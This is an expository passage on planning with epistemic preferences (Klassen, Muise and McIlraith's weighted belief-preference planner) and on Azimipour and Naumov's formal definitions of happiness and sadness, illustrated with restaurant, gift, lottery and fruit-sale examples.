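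Klassen, Muise and McIlraith (2023), in *Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, developed a planner that handles preferences about what agents believe. A planner is a program that looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. In one of their examples, an agent has to move an object from the living room to the kitchen and prefers that Bob know the new location but Alice not. In another, an agent changes the password on its bank account and prefers that others not know the new password, or not even know that it has changed.

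Some of these preferences might make robots safer. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith pointed out earlier that a household robot might rearrange the kitchen cupboards so that a person no longer knows where things are. If the robot's goal is only to have things in certain places, it may rank a plan that leaves the person confused no lower than one that doesn't. If it also prefers the person to have true beliefs, it ranks the second plan higher.

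The planner differs from the logic of ▷ in three ways:

- It represents belief instead of knowledge, so agents can be wrong.
- It evaluates the beliefs that agents will have at the end of the plan, as the planning agent expects them to be.
- It gives each preference a weight and looks for a plan that reaches the goal and has the highest total weight.

Weights suit the robot better than ▷ would. If the robot preferred under ▷ that the person know where the cups are, it would have to rank every outcome in which the person knows above every outcome in which the person doesn't, however badly the rest of the kitchen turned out. With weights, it can care about the person's beliefs and still put something more important first.

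Klassen and colleagues tested the planner on puzzles in which agents move around and share secrets, sometimes falsely. In one puzzle with eight agents, the planner found a seven-step plan when it considered only the goal. With preferences added for the agents to have correct beliefs, it found a 32-step plan that satisfied 60 of the 128 preferences. No plan could satisfy more than 64, because the preferences came in pairs, one for an agent to correctly believe a statement and one for it to correctly believe the opposite, and an agent cannot believe both.

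### Happiness about what is already settled

Preferences under ▷ concern questions that are still open for the agent, but people also care about how things have turned out. Azimipour and Naumov's definition of happiness covers these settled matters, since to be happy about φ an agent must know φ and rank the worlds where φ is true above those where it is false. Their definition of sadness differs only in reversing the ranking.

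The comparison covers all the worlds in the model, not just those the agent cannot tell apart. If it covered only those worlds, there would be no pairs to check, and she would count as both happy and sad about everything she knows that is false in some world. This would violate one of Azimipour and Naumov's axioms, that nobody is both happy and sad about the same thing.

The restaurant example is a version of the Battle of the Sexes after both players have seen the result. Sanaz wants Russian food and Pavel wants Iranian food, but each would rather eat with the other than alone. Suppose they are both in the Russian restaurant, Sanaz's best outcome. She is happy that they are both there, but she is not happy that she herself is there, because that is also true in a world where Pavel has gone to the Iranian restaurant, and she ranks that world below the two of them eating Iranian food together.

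Pavel is neither happy nor sad that they are both in the Russian restaurant, because it is worse for him than eating together in the Iranian one but better than eating alone. They are both happy that they are in the same restaurant, and each is happy that the other is happy about it.

Whether one person can be happy about another's happiness depends on what they know. In the gift example, Sanaz is happy that Pavel is happy only if his thank-you note arrives. Pavel can never be happy that she is happy, because she doesn't reply to the note and he can't tell whether she received it. If she never sends a gift, she is sad that he is sad about not having one. He doesn't know this, since for all he knows she sent one and it got lost.

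Because the ranking is fixed, these emotions are easy to predict. If an agent is happy about φ in one world, it is happy about φ in every world where it knows φ. In another of their examples, Sanaz, Pavel and Omar each hold a lottery ticket and have seen only their own. Exactly one ticket wins. If Sanaz has won, she knows that Pavel has lost and that he is sad about it. But Pavel doesn't know that she is happy, because Omar might have won instead. Sanaz is happy that she won but not that Pavel lost, because if she had lost, she wouldn't care whether Pavel or Omar won.

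We can also predict some emotions from knowledge-informed preferences. Suppose an agent cannot yet tell any worlds apart and prefers φ to ¬φ, where φ is factual and might be true or false. Every φ-world in the model then ranks above every ¬φ-world. If the agent learns φ, it will be happy about φ, and if it learns ¬φ, it will be sad about ¬φ. (As with regret, the model has to keep the worlds that the news rules out.)

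Alex has such a preference outside the store, even though he doesn't prefer any fruit to another. He ranks every purchase at a sale price above every purchase at a regular price, so he prefers "the fruit I buy is on sale" to "the fruit I buy is not on sale". He can't act on this until he learns which fruit is on sale. But we can already predict that if he buys apples on sale, he will be happy that his fruit was on sale. He won't be happy that he bought apples, because he would rather have bananas on sale than apples at the regular price.
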